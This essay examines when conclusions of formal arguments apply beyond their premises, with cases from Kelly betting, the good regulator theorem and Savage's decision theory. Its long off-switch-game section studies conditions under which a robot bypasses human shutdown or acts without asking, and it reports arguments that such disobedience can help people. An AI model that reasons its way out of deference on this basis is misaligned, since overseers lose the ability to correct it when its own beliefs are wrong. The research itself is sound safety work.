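# Scope limits of formal arguments: applying conclusions beyond their premises

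## What a formal argument proves, and what it needs before it applies

In a formal argument, the author states every assumption, and each step follows from earlier ones by rule. Mathematical proofs are the standard example. Economists and decision theorists use formal arguments to reach conclusions about markets and rational choice, software engineers use them to show that programs are correct, and AI safety researchers use them to reason about AI systems that do not exist yet. Anyone who accepts the assumptions and the steps has to accept the conclusion. But the argument does not establish the conclusion for a case in which an assumption fails, so anyone applying it to a new case needs to check the assumptions first.

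A premise (or assumption) is a statement that the derivation uses without proving it. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All metals sink in water; sodium is a metal; therefore sodium sinks in water" is valid but unsound, because sodium floats. A reader can check that the argument is valid without knowing anything about metals, but checking whether it is sound requires evidence about how metals behave in water.

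Written out in full, a theorem has the form "if P1, P2, …, Pn, then C". The proof establishes that whole conditional, not C alone, but people remember and quote C, while the premises are left in the definitions at the front of the paper. For example, the conclusion "the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees" depends on Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that exactly one line through a point not on a given line runs parallel to that line. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, uses this case to show what happens when the premise is forgotten. Greek geometers measuring a field would have found a sum very close to 180 degrees, but on the surface of a round earth the sum can be much larger. A triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees.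 Euclid's theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this triangle because the parallel postulate doesn't hold on a sphere.

In this example the flat plane is the model, the mathematical structure that the premises describe. The earth's surface is the target, the real situation to which somebody applies the conclusion. The scope of the argument is the set of cases in which all its premises hold. No field is perfectly flat, so strictly speaking no field is within the scope of Euclid's theorem, but the error is too small for a surveyor to notice. Flatness is an idealisation here, a premise that its user knows to be false of the target but adopts to make the derivation possible. Showing that an idealisation does no harm requires a separate argument.

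### Into the mathematics and back out

*An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics* (Bueno and Colyvan 2011) divides the use of mathematics into three steps. In immersion, the user maps the relevant features of the situation into a mathematical structure. In derivation, the user works out consequences entirely within that structure. In interpretation, the user reads the mathematical result back as a claim about the situation. A paper Bueno co-wrote (2019) applies the same scheme to physical laws, and a book by Bueno and French uses it to examine the application of mathematics.

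A surveyor who relies on Euclid to measure a triangular field performs immersion, derivation and interpretation. Immersion treats the boundary posts as points and the taut strings between them as straight lines in a plane. Derivation shows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. Interpretation predicts that the angles measured at the posts will add up to the same number. Only the derivation is mathematics. The other two steps rest on bridge premises, which are claims, outside the proof, that the target resembles the model in the respects the proof uses. In this case, the bridge premises are that the field is flat enough and that the instrument measures the angle the theorem is about. No proof could establish them, because posts, strings and instruments do not occur in it. They need separate evidence, and rechecking the derivation does not provide it.

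Bridge premises are easy to miss because, as Binmore writes, the usual format of definitions, axioms, proof and theorem "closes the mind to factors that are not written into the formalism." A reader sees a numbered list of premises and assumes the conclusion depends on nothing else. The list contains every premise the theorem needs, but applying the theorem requires others.

### The Kelly betting rule

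A result about gambling illustrates both kinds of bridge premise. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and a bettor can repeatedly stake any part of her money on heads at even odds. *A new interpretation of information rate*, published in 1956 by Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, gives the standard answer to how much she should stake.

Say she starts with wealth 1 and stakes the same fraction f of what she has in every round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so after W wins and L losses she has (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. As the rounds go on, the law of large numbers pushes the share of wins towards 0.6, and the average growth in the logarithm of her wealth settles at

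g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 0.2. In general, for an even-money bet won with probability p, the best fraction is 2p − 1. At a 20% stake, g is 0.0201, which is growth of about 2.0% a round. At stakes above roughly 39%, g is negative, and the bettor's wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run even though every bet is in her favour.

According to the theorem, a 20% stake yields a higher long-run growth rate than any other fixed fraction if the rounds are independent, the chance of winning is always 0.6, the odds are even, and the bettor can stake any fraction for as long as she likes. This is correct, but it does not follow that she should stake 20%, because the theorem has no premise about what anybody wants. That advice also needs the premise that her aim is the highest long-run growth rate.

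Another bettor might want the highest probability-weighted average wealth. Each round multiplies that average by 1 + 0.2f, which is largest when f is 1, so she stakes everything every round. After ten rounds her mean wealth is 1.2^10, or 6.19 times the start, against 1.04^10, or 1.48 times, for the Kelly bettor. All of her mean wealth comes from one sequence, ten wins in a row, which has a probability of 0.6% and leaves her with 1,024 times her starting money. In every other case she loses everything. Most people would hate to bet like this, but the mathematics of the coin doesn't include their preferences.

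Between these two lie any number of other aims. The economist Paul Samuelson, the best-known critic of the Kelly rule, described three investors in letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba, who discusses them in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (2016). Each has a different utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each level of wealth, and each maximises expected utility, the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is minus one divided by her wealth. Dick is therefore a Kelly bettor. Giving the three of them the 60% coin, and adding the bettor who cares only about average wealth, produces these figures:

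| What the bettor maximises | Stake each round | Mean wealth after ten rounds | Median wealth after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wealth | 100% | 6.19 | 0 |
| Average square root of wealth (Tom) | 38% | 2.10 | 1.01 |
| Average logarithm of wealth (Dick, Kelly) | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Average of minus one over wealth (Harriet) | 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes another measure, the growth rate divided by its standard deviation. The best stake on this same coin is zero by that measure.

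A long game does not make the Kelly rule optimal for every bettor. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, agrees that the growth-maximiser is "virtually certain" to end a long sequence richer. In our example, the 20% bettor is almost certain to be ahead of the other three after ten thousand rounds. Defenders of the rule have often felt that, although tastes may differ over ten rounds, all four should therefore bet 20% over ten thousand. Samuelson calls it a "false corollary" that the growth-maximising strategy is optimal for any finite number of rounds, or becomes a good approximation to the optimum as the number grows. He shows that it is suboptimal at every length for the family of utility functions that includes Tom's and Harriet's. The reason is visible in the table, where Tom's best stake is 38% in every round when the rounds are independent,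 so it never moves towards Dick's.

A strategy that is almost sure to win can still be the wrong choice, because the unlikely outcomes may be large enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the rest. In an earlier paper, *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson illustrates this with the St Petersburg game, a lottery whose expected payout is infinite. However high a price a player pays for each turn, the probability that he comes out ahead approaches one as he keeps playing. Someone who considered only that probability would have to accept any price.

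Ziemba, who is on the Kelly side of the dispute, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and gives an example that supports them. He simulated 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, 1,000 times, starting from a wealth of 1,000. The median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, and 166 of the 1,000 runs ended above 100,000. One run ended at 18, a loss of more than 98%. Bettors who staked half the Kelly fraction had a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145. Harriet would focus on the run that ended at 18 and Tom on the runs that ended above 100,000, and neither would be mistaken.

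Defenders of the Kelly rule dispute whether any of this counts against using it. Ziemba quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who points out that with probability one there comes a time after which the growth-maximiser stays ahead for good. Markowitz thinks it fair to say that she "does better in the long run", but grants that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not follow her. He also identifies a premise that would make the rule optimal in the limit, which is that the investor attaches utility to the growth rate she achieves and this utility stays the same however long the game lasts. The rule is generally not optimal if she attaches utility to final wealth instead. The blog post *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that the rule has attractive properties whatever the utility function. Its author has no clear idea what his own utility function is, but he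 knows that he wants to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin.

These reasons are decent, and probably good enough for many people, but they are all claims about what the bettor wants. *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of online notes, quotes Kelly himself as saying that his use of the logarithm has "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. He used it because logarithms add up over repeated bets. He also described a man whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man's gains add instead of multiplying, so the case for the logarithm disappears. *Criteria for Choice Among Risky Ventures* (Latane, 1959), an early argument for the growth rule, likewise separates the goal of a decision from a subgoal and from the criterion that serves the subgoal. Advocates who drop the distinction overreach. Ross (1999) complains that their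 position amounts to judging every other utility function irrational. Ziemba's list of successful investors who seem to bet the Kelly way gives these advocates little support. He admits that the evidence for George Soros and Warren Buffett is circumstantial, and a list of people picked for their success leaves out anyone who bet the same way and lost.

Interpretation can fail when "optimal" in the theorem becomes "what you should do". Immersion can fail too, as an experiment with real money shows. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of heads. With no cap on winnings, a player who bet the Kelly fraction on 300 flips would have had an expected final balance of $3,220,637 and a median of $10,504. The organisers capped winnings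 at $250, and betting any constant 10% to 20% of the balance gave a 95% chance of reaching that cap. Only 21% of the players reached it, 28% went bust, and 18 of the 61 bet their whole balance on a single flip.

Under the Kelly rule, betting the whole balance is always a mistake if "wealth" in the theorem means the balance on the screen. But players also have wealth outside the game, as Viswanathan (2016) points out in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*. Take a player with logarithmic utility who has $25 in the game, $100 in the bank and one flip left. Her total wealth is $125 and the Kelly stake is 20% of that, or $25, so she should bet her whole balance. With more flips left she should hold some back, but the best first bet can still be large. Viswanathan puts it at about 66% of the balance for 25 flips and outside wealth 1,000 times the starting balance. The same theorem therefore supports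 different bets depending on whether "wealth" means the balance or everything the player owns.

Haghani and Dewey acknowledge this in a footnote, listing the players' outside capital and the cap among the reasons Kelly may not be the best rule for their game. Outside wealth cannot justify all of the players' bets, though. Forty-one of the players bet on tails at some point, and three quarters of those who answered the question afterwards said they had believed that the coin favoured heads. Haghani and Dewey also compare the coin with the stock market, where the bridge premises are harder to defend. Nobody tells an investor the odds, many investors doubt that one year's return is independent of the last, and extreme events are far more common than they would be if returns behaved like coin flips.

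### When a word changes meaning on the way out

People can also apply a conclusion beyond its scope, even when they have the right target, if a word in the proof means something different outside it. For example, people still cite the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) as showing that anything that controls its surroundings must carry a representation of them.

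Their set-up has a system, which can be in various states, and a regulator, which responds to them. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator responds to cold nights sometimes by lighting a heater and sometimes by closing a vent, and the two responses lead to different temperatures. It could reduce the entropy by choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature more often, so it is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses to a given state lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one response for each state and discard the rest without changing the outcomes. The result is the simplest optimal regulator, and it is a mapping, a rule that assigns one response to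 each state.

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. A two-line table that says to turn a heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm qualifies. So does a device that always makes the same response, if no other device does better, because a mapping may send every state to one value. Readers usually take "model" to mean something much richer, an inner replica from which one could work out how the system is built or predict what it will do next. Both senses differ from the one introduced earlier, a structure that premises describe. An online explainer, *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, quotes the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He says the claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information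 about them.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions, and that regulators which are not models can be just as successful, only needlessly complicated. Yet in their last paragraph they conclude from the theorem that the brain "must" model its environment. To reach that conclusion from the proof, a reader would have to grant that the brain is an optimal regulator in the entropy sense, that it is also the simplest one, and that following a fixed rule of response amounts to having a model in the sense that interests neurologists. They argue for none of these assumptions. Shifting between meanings of "model" in this way is equivocation, which is always a risk with representation theorems. These theorems prove that one can describe preferences obeying certain axioms as maximising some quantity.

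### A failed argument and a false conclusion

None of this shows that brains do not model their environments. Nothing follows about C from "if P, then C" and "not P", and inferring "not C" from them is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A failed premise removes the support that one argument gave to a conclusion, but it is not a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who had no other reason to believe the conclusion should go back to what she thought before she met the argument.

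The long-run argument for the Kelly rule does not apply to somebody who will bet on the 60% coin only once. But if her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a different argument still gives 20% as her best stake, because maximising her expected utility for a single bet means maximising 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), the same calculation as in the long-run argument.

Theorems of the form "C if and only if P" are an exception. A triangle has a right angle if and only if the squares of two of its sides add up to the square of the third, so a carpenter who finds that they don't add up can conclude that the corner is not a right angle. He can do so because the converse is also a theorem. Most results that people cite in practical disputes hold in one direction only, and critics need to check whether the converse holds as carefully as defenders need to check the premises.

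*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that artificial life research has many examples of systems that perform tasks with no apparent model in them, which suggests that the good regulator theorem of 1970 does not generalise easily beyond its restricted set-up. The paper offers a different argument for a similar intuition. The new argument covers any agent that can perform a regulation task, and it has its own premises that need to be checked.

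## Relaxing one assumption at a time: the off-switch game

An AI system that pursues a goal can have a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. But *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that, under certain premises, a robot that is unsure what a human wants does best by leaving its off switch alone. Other researchers have since weakened those premises one at a time. This method, known as robustness analysis, makes it possible to see which parts of the conclusion depend on which premise.

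### The game and its proof

The players are a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which pays U;
- switch itself off, which pays 0;
- wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting her decide. She can allow the action, which pays U, or press the switch, which pays 0.

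Both players receive the same payoff. The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions. Only the human knows the function, so the robot has to infer it from what she does.

Suppose the human is rational, so she allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. If the robot waits, the payoff is then the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of U, or less than 0. Writing E for a probability-weighted average,

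E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

For example, let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. If the human is perfectly rational, even a robot that is certain about U has no reason to disable its switch, because it neither gains nor loses by waiting.

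In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells a more everyday example from a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, one of the theorem's four authors. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Asking is then only slightly better, worth 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

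### A human who makes mistakes

The proof requires the human's choice to depend on U. If she flips a coin instead, waiting in the first example is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so the robot has no reason to let her switch it off.

Real people fall somewhere between the rational human and the coin. Say she makes the wrong choice with probability e. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, which is 6 − 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so the robot acts without her once e exceeds 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes:

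| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot acts if e exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.20 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, a robot that favours acting will wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good therefore won't wait for a human who errs 6% of the time. If she presses the switch, either the action is bad and she is right (probability 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.047), or it is good and she is wrong (0.95 × 0.06 = 0.057). By the robot's estimate, the action is still more likely to be good than bad.

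Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average. But Good's decision-maker is free to choose how to act on the information, while a robot that waits has to follow the human's answer. Neth points out that when the signal can mislead, an agent can value information without having reason to defer. The signal can be wrong even if the human is rational, for instance because the robot mishears her. If a bad line swaps yes and no with probability e, asking Alice about the second hotel is worth 40.5 − 41e, and Rob does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

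None of this would surprise Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. They also analyse a human who errs less often when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she is wrong about 12% of the time when the action is worth 10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

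σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of saying yes rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it that often at random. The first term offsets this loss and is larger when the robot is less certain and when her choices follow U more closely.

Beliefs are often not normally distributed, and human errors need not follow that curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both premises and allow any belief and any pattern of error. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if good, its average loss L if bad, the probability m that the human stops a good action, and the probability c that she stops a bad one. Acting beats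 waiting when

p × G × m > (1 − p) × L × c,

that is, when the human would destroy more value by stopping good actions than she would save by stopping bad ones. (The printed statement of their theorem has the wrong probability in one term, but the derivation below it has the right one.)

A single error rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake. For the robot that is 95% sure, acting is worth 9. If the supervisor catches every bad action but also stops 10% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 8.55, so her false alarms lead the robot to bypass her. If she misses 90% of the bad actions but never stops a good one, waiting is worth 9.05, and the robot waits. The error rate it tolerates also depends on the stakes. If a bad action is worth -100 instead of -10, the same robot tolerates an error rate of up to 34% before it acts alone.

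So a robot with a fallible human leaves the switch alone only if the human's error rate is below a threshold. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models the game in the same way, with one probability for the human's rationality and another for which action is better. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, since the 95% robot is uncertain and still bypasses a human who errs 6% of the time.

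### A robot with the wrong reward function

So far the robot has been uncertain about the relevant question, whether the action is good or bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is uncertain about what the human wants but has no doubt about what to do.

A parameter θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, describes the human's preferences. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. As CIRL requires, the robot doesn't know θ. But in 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot's reward function for the risky action is 2 + 52θ. By that function, the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it is better than the safe action for either value of θ. Learning more about θ therefore cannot change the robot's choice, and it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

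In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot causes a loss of 50. This lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, and because no outcome has a payoff above 2, no human strategy can make the total positive. A shutdown button helps only if the robot is hard-coded to obey it, because the faulty robot otherwise ignores it. With that hard-coding, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, which yields 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The loss returns if the robot can avoid the states in which the button works.

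In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which a robot follows orders for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps following orders after the trial. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software treats a better action and a worse one as the same. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, passes the trial, and then performs the worse action every time.

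Carey accepts that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply if the designers have made no errors in the reward function or in the robot's prior beliefs. He objects that people need an off switch mainly when the designers have made such an error, and the result does not hold in that case. Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 himself, so his example shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and he thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL.

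Neth points out that the proof also requires the robot to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such an agent will sometimes refuse free information because the information might mislead it. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally intractable in general, so a real system would at best approximate it. Neth shows that if there is any non-zero chance of failing to conditionalise, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility means rejecting information. This defeats a guarantee that the robot will defer, but it leaves open whether such situations are common, and a designer who only wants a strong tendency to defer might not be very worried.

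### Private information

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows, plus her own preferences. An advanced AI system might know a great deal that its supervisor does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the rational human but lets each player see only part of the situation. Russell co-wrote this paper too.

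Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant, the AI system, has a piece of code that is either legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
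| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy (her rule for what to do in each situation) is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes (3 − 1)/4, and modern code contributes 5/4, because the human agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on 1.0. The total is 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so an assistant that shares the human's payoff exactly, and works with a perfectly rational human, still bypasses her half the time. In one case out of four, it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have stopped if she had known it was legacy.

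Part of the original result still holds when the human doesn't know everything. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. The same is true if the assistant can tell her everything it has seen. In the file example, if the assistant reports whether the code is legacy or modern, the human gets all four cases right, the payoff rises to 2, and always waiting is optimal again. But by the same theorem, if the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, or if she can tell it everything she has seen, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never waits. Garber and colleagues also prove that better information for either player, or more messages between them, never lowers the payoff the two can achieve with optimal play.

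Garber and colleagues show with counterexamples that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant wait more. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always waits when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the assistant stops waiting for one of the two types of code, and the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another example, the assistant goes from always waiting to hardly ever waiting after adding one message to the set it can send.

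One reason is that waiting sends the human a signal. If the assistant asks only about modern code, a human who receives a question knows that the code is modern. But similar reversals occur even when the human ignores being asked, and in that case giving her better information can also lower the payoff. The more general explanation is that new information lets the pair run the code in a better set of cases, which may require either more waiting or less.

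Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant's refusal to wait can matter even if it raises the human's payoff, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They don't claim that their examples are typical, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

They also note that their game, like the original, assumes that asking does not itself lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this assumption. In the table of error rates above, a robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by asking a perfect human, so it would not ask if the interruption lowered the payoff by more than that.

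### From the theorem to the slogan

People often take this work to support the broader claim that uncertainty about human values makes an AI system accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encourage this reading by concluding that "an appropriate level of uncertainty" about objectives "leads to safer designs". Neth reports that Russell's book treats the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

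"The Off-Switch Game" makes a case for generalising that has some force. It compares the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model that stands in for many more complicated situations, and suggests that its central lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, should hold in those situations too. It also tells designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants waits more but produces less value for the human. The paper acknowledges a serious limit of the model, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn about U from them, and then decide for itself.

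They can also argue that a robot is sometimes right not to defer, as with the toddler. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than an obedient one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such disobedience is desirable, as Milli and colleagues held, or a flaw, as Carey held. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on them.

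The answer depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. Take a human with an error rate of 10% and a robot that is 95% sure its action is good. If that confidence is justified, acting yields 9 and waiting yields 8.5, so the human is better off when the robot ignores the switch. But if the true probability is 60%, acting yields 2 and waiting would have yielded 5. The robot makes the same calculation in both cases, so it cannot use the calculation to tell which case it is in. This is why Carey's objection is hard to answer from inside the model. The theorem's case for deference relies on the robot's own beliefs, and people want an off switch partly to protect themselves if those beliefs are wrong.

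The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma supports the weaker claim that uncertainty can give a robot a reason to wait. Whether that reason outweighs the others depends on the game's payoffs and probabilities. In the original game, more uncertainty means more waiting when beliefs are normally distributed. This need not hold when the robot has private information, since Garber and colleagues show that an assistant that knows less may wait less.

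### Deference from other premises

An AI system might still accept shutdown for another reason, and several recent papers start from different premises. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result needs a system that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models when a system should defer to people with limited capacity for oversight, without relying on uncertainty about preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents with incomplete preferences, which would not need that uncertainty either, while *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which the robot assists a human.

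Nayebi (2025) gets the strongest guarantee in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using a version of Garber's game. Corrigible systems let people correct them or turn them off. Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task itself. The deference utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or shutting itself off. Its weight is so large that nothing the agent could gain on truthfulness, side effects or the task makes up for losing it. If task payoffs range from −10 to +10, for example, the weight on deference has to be more than ten times the weight on the task, with a further margin for the other utilities.

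An agent with exactly these utilities always waits when it can, whatever it knows and however irrational the human is, so the counterexamples of Wängberg and Garber do not apply to it. It waits because the premises include a direct reward for waiting. In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it wants to serve the human, and the game also gives a reason to think that deference is good for her. Nayebi has to supply that reason separately, and he proves that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off on average. In the first example above, a human who errs 70% of the time makes waiting worth −1, and Nayebi's agent would wait anyway. His proof that the agent benefits people still needs a human who is close to rational. It assumes she is vigilant, meaning that she presses the switch whenever she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown.

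Guaranteed deference also lowers the payoff in the file-deletion game, where an assistant that always waits and cannot say which code it has gets 1 instead of 7/4.

Since developers would have to train these utilities into a system, Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. The probability of a violation is at most the total error times a constant, which is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. His abstract describes the error as mean-squared, which is an average, but the theorem limits the largest error over every possible history. That is much harder to check, because a system can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare case. A sign error like Carey's in the deference term would push this bound on the probability above 1, where it rules nothing out.

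## Savage's decision theory outside the small worlds it was built for

The proof about the off-switch game assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. The best-known argument that a rational agent should do this comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey seven axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. He meant the theory for "small worlds", which are simplified descriptions of a single problem. Binmore complains that economists now apply it to every decision.

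### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act assigns one consequence to each state.

His own example is an omelette. A man takes over the cooking from his wife, who has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. The sixth egg may be rotten, and he has three options. Savage gave no utilities, so the ones in brackets are only for illustration:

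| | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg lost (7) | Five-egg omelette (8) |

If the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 9.0, breaking it into the saucer 8.8, and throwing it away 7.1.

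Savage does not start from such numbers. He starts from the person's preferences between acts and derives the numbers from them. Four of his axioms matter here:

- She can rank all acts, and the ranking is consistent.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers. Savage calls the idea behind this axiom the sure-thing principle.
- Learning something about the state never reverses her preference between two consequences.
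- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.

The other three axioms rule out a person who is indifferent to everything, require that the states can be divided into events as unlikely as one likes, and extend the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. Together, the seven axioms imply that exactly one probability function and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit) fit her preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had proved a similar theorem for gambles with known probabilities, but Savage derives the probabilities, as well as the utilities, from preferences. He used the axioms mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, and satisfying them doesn't make a person's probabilities accurate.

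The axiom about learning depends on how finely a person describes what may happen to them. A man who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic may prefer the bathing suit, then change his mind on hearing that there is no water nearby. Changes of mind like this seem to violate the axiom. Savage answers that the consequences are things like swimming with friends, or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than owning a bathing suit.

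### The two proverbs

Since an act covers every state, choosing an act means deciding in advance what to do whatever happens. Savage sums this up with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasts it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Taken to its logical extreme, the first proverb would mean choosing a single detailed plan for the rest of one's life, which Savage calls "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human ability.

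Critics often quote these words as a verdict on using the theory for any large problem. Binmore does this, as does *Are rational actor models “rational” outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012). In the book, the words refer only to the plan for a whole life, but Savage goes on to say that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess by the principle either, even after cutting the states and acts down to the narrowest reasonable limits. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), a reply to the critics Kay and King, Savage's son notes that he and they had both quoted this passage in their books.

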